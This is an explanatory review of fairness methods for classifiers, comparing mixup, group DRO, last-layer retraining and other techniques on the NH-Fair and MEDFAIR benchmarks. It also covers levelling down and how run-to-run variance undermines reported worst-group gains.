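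Halevy and colleagues measured fairness by multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual rates in every group and for every range of predictions. A group's violation is the size of its mismatch. They compared each method with ordinary training by averaging two percentages, the rise in balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) and the fall in the worst group's violation, so a positive score means improvement on average.

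They also tested parts of fair mixup separately. The full method balances each batch between a group and everyone else, blends examples across the two, and adds a fairness penalty. The table shows the scores for balancing alone, plain mixup, full fair mixup, and post-processing, which uses a quarter of the training data to learn corrections for each group and range of predictions.

| Method | Employment, all groups | Employment, disabled people only | Income, larger groups | Income, disabled people only |
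|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing alone | −2.69 | +2.08 | −4.26 | −12.29 |
| Plain mixup | +2.89 | −23.20 | +1.30 | +3.20 |
| Fair mixup for demographic parity | −3.41 | +3.84 | −3.39 | −10.11 |
| Post-processing alone | +8.31 | −15.28 | +9.97 | −17.82 |
| Plain mixup and post-processing | +10.36 | −29.27 | +14.22 | −11.37 |

The best score in the study, +14.22%, came from combining plain mixup with post-processing. Post-processing alone accounted for 9.97 percentage points of that. Balanced accuracy fell slightly with this combination, so the score must reflect a drop of about 29% in the worst group's calibration violation, not 14% fewer mistakes by the classifier.

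Balancing alone, without blending or a penalty, produced the largest loss from fair mixup's ingredients, −12.29%. In the same setting, versions that added blending scored between −10.78% and −12.09%, and versions that also added a fairness penalty scored between −10.11% and −11.92%. Balancing was therefore harmful and blending reduced the loss, while the effect of the penalty was inconclusive. Halevy and colleagues suggest that balancing hurts because when a small group limits the size of a batch, the batch also contains few people from outside that group, so the network learns less about everybody.

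Plain mixup improved the score in nine of ten combinations of task and groups. In the tenth, employment with disabled people as the only group, it worsened the score by 23.20%. Ordinary training was already much better calibrated for disabled people than for the small racial groups, so a modest change could look large as a percentage. Fair mixup helped only in that setting, which was the closest to its original design, with a single large group and a label that is naturally yes or no.

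Yao and colleagues found plain mixup useless or harmful on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they measured something different, so their findings don't necessarily contradict the results above. Softer labels can improve calibration by keeping a network from being overconfident, without changing which features it relies on. The name also causes confusion, since "mixup" in a results table may refer to any of several pairing rules. Tan and colleagues, for example, blend cases from different demographic groups.

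### Where blending fails

Averaging two records may produce one that doesn't describe a plausible person. In census data, blending a married manager with a single waiter gives a person who is half married and works half in each occupation. *Contrastive Mixup* (2021) warns that categorical columns make such improbable cases likely, and blends the network's internal representations instead. *ExcelFormer* (2023) raises the related problem that labels in tabular data often follow irregular patterns, which mixup can smooth away. Halevy and colleagues' census results show that blending raw records can still be useful, at least for calibration.

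Mixup also assumes that labels change linearly between examples. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are equally common and the correct output is the square of the input. An even blend of −1 and 1 has an input of 0 and a label of 1, but the correct output at 0 is 0. Averaged over all random pairs and weights, the blended labels are too high by 2/9, so a model that fits the original data perfectly is no longer the best one under mixup. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that mixup minimises the ordinary training loss under mild conditions, but also constructs a case in which it does not.

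Blending examples from different groups can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a blood test gives a reading of 1 for sick younger patients, 3 for sick older patients and 2 for healthy patients of any age. Blending a sick younger patient with a sick older one gives a reading of 2 with the label "sick", but every real patient with that reading is healthy. Same-label blending is safest when the groups differ by a shift unrelated to the label, as in the bird example. The theorems of Yao and colleagues and of Welfert and colleagues both assume this kind of shift.

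Very small groups create another difficulty, because blending reuses the same few examples. Under LISA's same-background rule, the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land supply about 37% of the training material on Waterbirds, so each appears in many blends. If all 56 showed ducks, blending them would not produce a gull. The theorem that gives LISA a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or plain mixup reflects this limit. It contains an error term proportional to 1/(πn), where πn is the number of cases in each minority group, so the guarantee weakens as those groups shrink.

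Some newer methods therefore generate new examples instead of averaging existing ones. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that methods which add no new samples, such as group DRO and last-layer retraining, work poorly when minority groups have extremely few examples. It also criticises an earlier method that cuts up and recombines training images, because the resulting images can be only as varied as the existing pieces.

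*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that generated cases can differ from real ones and so introduce new bias. It also finds that the mix of synthetic cases that best reduces the gap in true-positive rates need not give every group equal numbers, especially when the developer wants to preserve accuracy.

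## What the methods cost in accuracy, compared side by side

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and tested it against baselines their authors had chosen and tuned. These papers use different networks, tasks and definitions of a group, so readers can learn little about how much each method reduces accuracy by comparing figures across them. A benchmark runs all the methods under the same conditions. Tan and colleagues published one for image classifiers, called NH-Fair, in February 2026.

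NH-Fair compares ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven datasets: CelebA, UTKFace, HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k, Waterbirds, FairFace and Facet. FairFace has about 100,000 photographs of faces to classify by race, and Facet has about 30,000 photographs in which the task is to say whether a person's face is visible. Both define groups by gender. Every method started from the same small network, already trained on ImageNet. For each method on each dataset, a search program tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, and Tan and colleagues averaged the results of five runs. The experiments took over 10,000 GPU hours.

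### The no-harm test and its four zones

A method passes the no-harm test if no group does worse than it would under ordinary training:

loss_g(new model) ≤ loss_g(ordinary model), for every group g

This test is only as demanding as the ordinary model used for comparison, so Tan and colleagues took the best score that any ordinary model had reached for each group and chose the model closest to that pair of scores. Suppose the best scores are 92 for a group with 80% of the cases and 86 for a group with 20%. A model that scores 91 and 84 is √(1² + 2²), or 2.2, from that pair, while one that scores 92 and 82 is 4.0 away. The rule picks the first, although the second has the higher average across all cases (90.0 against 89.6).

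Each model from another method then falls into one of four zones, depending on how its two groups compare with the ordinary model's:

| Zone | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Model chosen within the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | gains | gains | smallest accuracy gap |
| Sub-optimal | gains | loses | smallest accuracy gap |
| Degradation | loses | loses | closest to the ordinary model |
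| Unwanted | loses | gains | none |

Tan and colleagues go down the table and select a model from the first zone that contains one. In the Degradation zone, they don't select for the smallest gap, because random guessing would have a very small gap. They select models using validation data, then check them on test data.

### Scores on four datasets

The two tables give the average and standard deviation over five runs for six of the alternatives. The figures are accuracies for CelebA and Waterbirds and AUCs for the two skin datasets, all in percent. LAFTR trains an adversary on the representation, and GapReg penalises the difference between the groups' average scores. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images and uses no group labels. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes, which could have altered skin tone. For last-layer retraining they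 used deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the final layer on data balanced between the groups.

| Average score | CelebA | HAM10000 | Fitzpatrick17k | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 88.4 ± 1.8 | 89.7 ± 1.0 | 85.6 ± 1.4 |
| LAFTR | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 1.8 | 91.0 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.5 |
| GapReg | 85.6 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 3.2 | 89.6 ± 1.1 | 86.5 ± 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.1 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 2.7 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 85.5 ± 1.5 |
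| Mixup | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 86.5 ± 2.4 | 90.6 ± 0.9 | 87.7 ± 1.1 |
| RandAugment | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.3 | 91.3 ± 0.5 | 86.1 ± 1.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 87.1 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 0.9 | 89.8 ± 1.4 |

| Worst-group score | CelebA | HAM10000 | Fitzpatrick17k | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 84.7 ± 2.0 | 88.4 ± 1.1 | 84.2 ± 0.9 |
| LAFTR | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 3.6 | 89.7 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 2.1 |
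| GapReg | 83.2 ± 0.4 | 82.6 ± 3.7 | 88.5 ± 2.6 | 85.7 ± 4.1 |
| Group DRO | 83.5 ± 0.2 | 84.0 ± 3.0 | 90.1 ± 0.9 | 84.5 ± 1.7 |
| Mixup | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 2.3 | 89.4 ± 1.9 | 86.0 ± 1.5 |
| RandAugment | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 3.3 | 90.2 ± 1.0 | 84.5 ± 2.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 89.1 ± 1.7 |

Groups here are defined by attribute alone, so the worst-group scores on Waterbirds are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

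No method was best on every dataset. On CelebA, none of the six methods raised worst-group accuracy by more than about 0.1 points, and mixup lowered it by one point. On HAM10000, none improved on ordinary training for the worse-off age group. Five lowered that group's average AUC, four by two to three points and group DRO by 0.7, although the runs varied by about as much. The clearest improvements were on Fitzpatrick17k, where RandAugment and group DRO each added about 1.7 points for the worse-off skin type, and on Waterbirds, where last-layer retraining added 4.9 points.

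On Tan and colleagues' equalized-odds scale, where 100 means full parity, GapReg raised the score from 81.9 to 93.9 on CelebA and from 88.2 to 98.2 on HAM10000. Average accuracy on CelebA fell by about one point, and average AUC on HAM10000 fell by 3.4. MCDP, which penalises the largest local difference between the two groups' score distributions, had a demographic-parity score of 93.1 on CelebA, compared with 67.2 for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was more than six points lower, at 80.3%. On HAM10000 it scored above 99.5 for both kinds of parity. Scores that close to 100 are suspect when only 14% of lesions are malignant, because a classifier that called every lesion benign would score exactly 100 on both.

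RandAugment helped most consistently. It was in the Optimal zone on all seven datasets, and on the four datasets that Tan and colleagues timed, it took only about 2% more computing time than ordinary training, compared with 46% more for LAFTR. But the zones don't account for chance, and RandAugment's gain for the worse-off group on CelebA was 0.1 points, less than the spread between runs. Its gains on FairFace and Fitzpatrick17k are more convincing.

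### Which zone each method reached on test data

The next table shows how many times each method reached each zone on test data across the seven datasets. The last column counts the datasets where the method reached the same zone on validation data.

| Method | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Degradation | Unwanted | Same zone as in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
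| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 of 7 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 7 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 of 7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 7 |

A developer who trusted the validation data would therefore often have been wrong about which groups gained. The most striking case is last-layer retraining, which looked harmless on all seven datasets in validation but helped both groups on only two in testing. One plausible reason is that this method often uses validation data to refit the final layer, in which case the validation score isn't an independent check.

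The results for the 13 alternatives cover 90 combinations of method and dataset, with one missing because one method can't handle FairFace's seven categories. Compared with the ordinary model, both groups gained in 29 combinations and both lost in 39. Only the worse-off group gained in 9, and only the better-off group gained in 13. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, since even a method with no real effect would give each group results slightly above or below the ordinary model's.

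LAFTR's average worst-group accuracy on Facet was 68.6%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary training, but its standard deviation across runs was 8.6 points, compared with 1.0 for ordinary training. A single outlying run could produce both the higher average and the larger spread, so the average may be misleading.

### How strong the baseline was

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the specialised methods do not significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training. Their extra experiments suggest that the baseline could have been stronger still. The main search chose between two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. They later tried two others, AdamW and Adagrad, with ordinary training only:

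| Worst-group score | Ordinary training, main comparison | Ordinary training with AdamW | Ordinary training with Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 88.4 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| Waterbirds | 84.2 | 86.3 | 87.1 |

Changing the optimiser helped the worse-off group more than any of the six methods in the earlier tables did on Fitzpatrick17k, and more than five of them did on Waterbirds. The six methods might also have improved with these optimisers, so this doesn't prove that they are useless. But researchers who tune their own method and leave the baseline on default settings could easily report a two-point gain that comes from the tuning.

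The rule for choosing among trained models also affects the results. For group DRO on HAM10000, choosing the settings with the highest overall AUC gave a worst-group AUC of 85.2%, slightly above ordinary training, while choosing by the no-harm rule gave 84.0%, slightly below it. The no-harm rule is based partly on having a small gap between groups on validation data, which may not carry over to new images.

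### Why gains on Waterbirds do not carry over

Last-layer retraining raised the worst-group score on Waterbirds by 4.9 points. On the six datasets with demographic groups, its effect ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.9 (on FairFace). Resampling, mixup and several other methods also improved accuracy and parity on Waterbirds but rarely did so elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the link between a bird and its background is easier to break than the subtler differences between groups of people, and they advise against relying on Waterbirds to judge fairness methods.

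Their tests of general-purpose vision-language models point the same way. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, with no training on these tasks, reached 91.3% on the worse-off Waterbirds group, higher than every method in the comparison. On CelebA it reached 66.0%, about 18 points below ordinary training. (These models may have seen some of the test images during their original training.)

On Waterbirds, group DRO had an equalized-odds score of 67.3 in NH-Fair, almost the same as the 66.5 for ordinary training, although Sagawa and colleagues had found a large improvement on that dataset. The difference may come from how the groups were defined. Sagawa and colleagues used four groups, so the algorithm could raise the weight of waterbirds on land. With only two groups, birds on water and birds on land, the 56 waterbirds on land share a weight with thousands of landbirds. NH-Fair's list of settings lets resampling,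 which had an equalized-odds score of 90.9, balance either the attribute alone or attribute and label together, but includes no such choice for group DRO.

### Earlier results on medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) had already found much the same for medical images in *MEDFAIR*. They compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including LAFTR, group DRO, resampling and the conditional adversaries of Zhao and colleagues, on ten datasets ranging from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They trained over 7,000 models, with three seeds for each experiment, and measured AUC for groups defined by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time.

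No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training on average AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on data from the same source but below it on data from elsewhere. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use group labels, ranked best for both average and worst-group AUC. It sometimes widened the gap while raising AUC for every group.

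Zong and colleagues compared two rules for choosing among ordinary models. The first picked the model with the best overall result. The second picked the one with the best worst-group AUC, provided that no other model did better for one group without doing worse for another. The second rule significantly improved worst-group AUC, with no significant loss of overall AUC. A developer can apply it without changing the training algorithm, but needs group labels for the validation data. Pfohl and colleagues, who worked with tables of clinical records, found no such benefit for the worst group's AUC in predicting hospital deaths.

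Both benchmarks used the same statistical test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. For k methods and N datasets, two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are further apart than

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where q is a constant that grows slowly with k. In NH-Fair's test, with 13 methods and seven datasets, this comes to 3.31 × √(182 / 42), or 6.9 places out of 13. Zong and colleagues had about 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, which lowers the requirement to about 3.4 places out of 11. Modest but real improvements could easily go undetected, especially in NH-Fair. "Not significantly better" therefore doesn't mean "no better", though it does rule out a method that beats the others almost everywhere.

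### What last-layer retraining adds

Last-layer retraining takes little compute, and it needs group labels only for the data used in the retraining. Earlier studies had even reported gains when that data was no better balanced than the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. They defined groups by label and attribute together and ran each experiment with three seeds.

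Their first idea was that ordinary training squeezes all the representations with the same label into nearly a single point, which large groups dominate. New data would not be squeezed, so refitting on it might give a less biased boundary. The experiments didn't support this, because the representations never collapsed to a point, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when its data was better balanced than the original training data, and it did worse when its data was less balanced. With the same imbalance in both stages and no other adjustment, retraining either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.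 Teney and colleagues had similarly concluded that much of selective mixup's success came from resampling.

Methods that seem to work without group labels can still balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, gives each case in the refit a weight proportional to

exp(−γ × p)

with a further adjustment for how common its label is. Here p is the probability that the first model gave to the true label, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, a case with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of a case with p = 0.9. As with Just Train Twice, the cases that the first model got badly wrong tend to come from the minority groups, so these groups count for more.

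This helps to explain NH-Fair's results. Balancing groups can break a link between an attribute and a label, as on Waterbirds, but it doesn't fix blurred images, wrong labels or a disease that is harder to see in one group. Even on benchmarks with spurious correlations, better balance does not always help. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues' main comparisons cover only worst-group accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy the better-off groups lost.

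### Coverage of the worst group

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026), Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima measured coverage rather than accuracy. They asked whether a model whose worst-group accuracy has improved through training also produces reliable label sets for that group.

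In its simplest form, the procedure for a target of 90% coverage has three steps:

1. For each case in a calibration set, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. It finds the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new case, it returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The coverage guarantee applies to all cases together, not to each group. On Waterbirds, one ordinary model's prediction sets contained the correct bird type for 89% of all test images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration set, so it hardly affected the threshold. If its coverage is 51%, the remaining images need only 91% coverage for the overall rate to be 90%.

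As a remedy, Octadion and colleagues tested a separate threshold for each group. For a bird on land, the program compares the label "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. This requires information about the background but not the type of bird.

One study compared five ways of fitting a final layer, including ordinary training, last-layer retraining on balanced data and a version of group DRO. It tested each one with four networks on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, for eight settings in total. When all groups shared a threshold, worst-group coverage differed between the training methods by up to 35.8 percentage points in a single setting. When each group had its own threshold, the difference never exceeded 2.4 points. On Waterbirds with features from the CLIP network, last-layer retraining with a shared threshold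 reached 85.0% worst-group coverage, while the ordinary model with separate thresholds reached 85.4% without retraining.

However, high coverage is easier to achieve than high accuracy. Both tasks have only two labels, so a set that contains both is always right but uninformative. A looser threshold for waterbirds on land also adds "waterbird" to the sets of some landbirds on land, making those sets less informative. With separate thresholds, the best of the group-robust methods still produced smaller sets for the worst group than ordinary training did in five of the six settings that allowed a comparison, though Octadion and colleagues consider this evidence too weak to rank the methods.

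Separate thresholds also don't help a user who needs a single answer. In the same study, last-layer retraining raised the standard network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.0% to 81.2%, and changing the thresholds for the sets would not produce that gain.

### Levelling down and justified losses

In NH-Fair, both groups often did worse than under ordinary training, sometimes even when parity scores improved. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the field's practice of measuring fairness only as equality between groups encourages this levelling down.

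Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can first flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this finds no further cancers in Black patients and misses more in white patients.

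A method that maximises accuracy under an equality rule will often find fewer cancers in the group where the model does better, because changing the predictions the model is least sure about, in either group, adds the fewest errors. Suppose each group has 100 patients with cancer, and the ordinary model finds 80 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. Finding 10 more in group 2 means also flagging 20 healthy patients, and finding another 10 means flagging 60 more. Removing the 18 least certain flags in group 1 would miss 10 patients with cancer and clear 8 without it.

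| Choice | Cancers found, group 1 | Cancers found, group 2 | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Help group 2 only | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Equalise at 70 | 70 | 70 | 12 |
| Equalise at 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

If we require equal detection rates and then minimize errors, we choose the third row. That choice misses 10 more cancers in group 1 than the second row and finds no more in group 2.

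Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. On Adult, Fairlearn's implementation of the reductions approach improved the chosen rate for the worse-off sex and reduced it for the other under each of three equality rules. A reweighting method in AIF360 did the same on a dataset of German loan applicants. They note that usually only the difference between groups is reported, which hides the reduction. They also cite an analysis by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for images found a smaller share of the positive cases in every group. In the earlier recomputation of adversarial debiasing on Adult, overall error similarly rose for both men and women.

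One reply is that a loss to the better-off group can be justified when the worse-off group gains from it. This is compatible with the objection, since Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that are not causally linked to anyone else's improvement. In some tasks the link is unavoidable. If a hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds, giving more to one group leaves fewer for the other. Zong and colleagues suggest prioritizing equality in such cases. For diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another, they suggest prioritizing the worst-off group's performance.

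It therefore matters which groups gained and which lost, and by how much. With two groups, adding the accuracy gap to the lower group's score gives the higher group's score, so NH-Fair's results allow the comparison. The table shows changes from ordinary training in percentage points:

| Method and dataset | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment, FairFace | +1.35 | +1.92 | +0.57 |
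| Last-layer retraining, Waterbirds | +4.89 | +3.49 | −1.40 |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | +0.25 | −0.60 | −0.85 |
| GapReg, CelebA | −0.59 | −1.45 | −0.86 |
| MCDP, CelebA | −6.63 | −5.87 | +0.76 |

Every group does better in the first two rows. RandAugment improved results for both men and women on FairFace but widened the gap between them, so a developer who judged models by the gap alone would have rejected it.

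In the third row, one group's accuracy rises while another's falls, but the changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Sagawa and colleagues' results for group DRO show this trade-off much more clearly. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 41 points, while average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points across their three datasets. Blond men make up under 1% of the CelebA training images, so in 10,000 similar images the method would classify about 35 more of them correctly but make at least 140 more errors overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the errors affect people and how much priority the worst-off group deserves.

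In the last two rows, accuracy fell for every group. On CelebA, GapReg reduced the accuracy gap between men and women and improved equalized odds, but it made predictions less accurate for both. A developer could defend this only by valuing parity for its own sake, which is hard to justify for a diagnosis but easier when the predictions decide who gets something scarce.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum rate that every group must reach. In the cancer example, requiring at least 70% of cases to be found in each group gives the second row, with 80 cancers found in group 1 and 70 in group 2. Requiring 80% gives the last row, where nobody with cancer is worse off but there are 60 additional errors, all false alarms in group 2.

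## How much results change from run to run

Many of the gains and losses in the benchmark comparisons are no larger than the spread between repeated runs. A worst-group score can change for three reasons even when the method stays the same. First, training involves random choices determined by the random seed, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Second, the test cases are only a sample, and the score would differ on another one. Third, developers choose hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) and a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training), and other choices would produce a different model.

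The "±" in a results table usually covers either variation between training seeds or sampling error from the choice of test cases, but not both. Training again with new seeds and testing on the same cases measures the seed variation. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test cases for one trained model, measures the sampling error. If the two are independent, their variances add, so a seed standard deviation of 3 points and a sampling error of 4 points make a total of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

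### Why the lowest of several scores looks too low

The sampling error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 80% on 100 cases, that is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from 72% to 88%. Halving its width takes four times as many cases.

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a classifier is truly 80% accurate on each of two groups, and each measured score is equally likely to be 76% or 84%. Both scores are 84% only a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters, the lower score is 76%, so the average worst-group score is

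0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 76 = 78%

although neither group's true accuracy is below 80%. The shortfall grows with the number of groups. With 100 test cases per group and independent, normally distributed errors, the expected results are:

| Number of groups, all truly at 80% | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 77.7% |
| 4 | 75.9% |
| 10 | 73.8% |
| 20 | 72.5% |
| 100 | 70.0% |

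The bias is small when one group truly scores far below the rest, as with ordinary training on Waterbirds, because that group then has the lowest score in almost every sample. It is largest when a method has brought all the groups to the same level, so it tends to make the methods that worked look worse than they are.

### Data order and small groups

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated which random choices in training matter most. They trained small networks to predict income and employment on Folktables data, and whether a person is smiling on CelebA. They measured the average of the gaps between women and men in true-positive and false-positive rates. Each network trained for 300 passes through the data, and the split into training and test data stayed fixed.

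Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks in each of three set-ups, varying only the initial weights, only the data order, or both. The final gaps hardly differed when only the initial weights varied, but varying only the data order spread them as widely as varying both. They also tracked each network's gap from pass 100 to pass 300. On the income task, the average correlation between gaps was 0.94 for networks with the same data order and different initial weights, compared with 0.04 for networks with the same initial weights and different data orders. The other two tasks gave similar results, as did other batch sizes and learning rates. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, weakened the pattern somewhat.

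The gaps fluctuate because the predictions for small groups fluctuate. Overall performance had settled by pass 100, but predictions for individual people kept changing. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the income data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other group. These changes have little effect on an overall score but a large effect on the true-positive rate for women.

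The gap depends mostly on the most recent batches. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different stages of 50 runs and continued training them all on the same sequence of batches. Within about one pass through the data, the checkpoints' gaps were similar, whatever their earlier training. Whether those gaps were small or large matched the gap at the end of the pass that the sequence was taken from.

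A developer can therefore choose an outcome by choosing the order of the training data. In another experiment, 50 trained networks received one more pass over the same data, with surplus cases placed first so that later batches had a chosen ratio of high-income to low-income women. This shifted accuracy between groups with little effect on overall accuracy, except at extreme ratios. A ratio of 1:1 reduced the gap between groups about as well as established mitigation methods, while a ratio of 1:3 made it wider than in the original networks. A developer could use this to help a small group, or to make a model look fairer or less fair than most models trained with the same method.

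Ganesh and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the variation with less computation. The gaps at passes 100 to 300 of a single run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs, so a researcher could evaluate 50 checkpoints from one run instead of training 50 networks. This works only if data order is the main source of variation and accuracy has settled. It may not suit a large network that trains for only a few passes, or an adversarial pair that has not converged.

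### Different models from the same seed

Training a classifier twice with the same random seed can still give different results. A graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and may add their results in a different order each time. Because computers round numbers, the order can change the last digit of the sum, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can differ slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Over thousands of training steps, these tiny differences can lead to a different model.

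In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (NeurIPS 2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained image classifiers with 22 bias-mitigation techniques and five baselines, 16 times each, keeping the seed, data order, initial weights, software and hardware the same. The largest difference between runs of the same technique was 12.6 percentage points, for a penalty method on CelebA whose demographic-parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%.

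This widely quoted figure is the range between the two most extreme runs, and the standard deviation was 2.9 points. The penalty was also designed for equalized odds, and on that measure its runs differed by up to 7.2 points, which is still larger than many of the improvements papers report.

Qian and colleagues tested gradient reversal on CIFAR-10S, a set of small photographs. They measured bias amplification, which is how far a model exaggerates the link between group and label in its training data. One run with gradient reversal scored 6.1%, against 7.8% for one run of the ordinary model, so the method seemed to help. Over 16 runs each, however, the averages were 8.7% with gradient reversal and 7.4% without it, a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. Single runs could contradict the averages in this way in 14 of the study's 154 comparisons between a technique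 and its baseline.

In a poster with the same title, Qian (2022) reports that the bias measure had a larger spread after mitigation than before in 53 of the 154 comparisons. Qian also highlights one run with a disparate-impact score of 17.9% and an identical rerun with a score of 20.4%. These scores fall on opposite sides of the 20% limit used in a US court case.

Qian and colleagues found 32 relevant papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2020, and only 11 of them evaluated their approach with more than one training run.

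### Adversarial and constrained training

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (December 2025) has some of the most direct evidence on adversarial debiasing. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The last column is the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates.

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | True-positive gap |
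|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Plain parity penalty | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| The paper's own penalty | 83.04 ± 0.51 | 2.13 ± 0.89 | 2.35 ± 1.15 |

The adversary's average parity gap is almost the same as that of ordinary training, but its standard deviation is about eight times as large. One run might have a gap of 9 points and another a gap of 24, so a researcher who trained once could report either a success or a failure. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* used ten different splits of the data, so this variation combines the effects of the seed, the training sample and the test sample. The paper also reports worst-group accuracy for four groups defined by sex and race. Its own penalty scored 80.3%, compared with 79.0% to 79.2% for three others. It gives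 no measure of spread for these scores, so readers can't tell whether the one-point lead is more than run-to-run variation.

Some adversarial methods may be more stable than others. For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (NeurIPS 2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on the Adult dataset and on images of coloured digits. They compared LAFTR, the conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, and a method that separates group information from the rest of the representation. Nearly all the methods were unstable in some experiments, but LAFTR was more stable than the rest.

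That ranking is based on three seeds per model. With three normally distributed results, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured value. Reddy and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best hyperparameters separately for each metric, so a method's accuracy and its parity score may come from different models. In NH-Fair, by contrast, LAFTR's results on Facet varied widely.

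Kliachkin and colleagues tested constrained training on census data and found that the spread over ten runs depended heavily on the algorithm. Qian and colleagues tested FairALM, an augmented Lagrangian method, on CelebA. Over 16 runs with the same seed, its gap in true-positive rates ranged from 19.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.6% to 24.7% for the baseline. FairALM's range was more than twice as wide, and its worst runs were no better than many baseline runs. Neither study reports the spread of the worst group's error.

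### Group DRO and mixup

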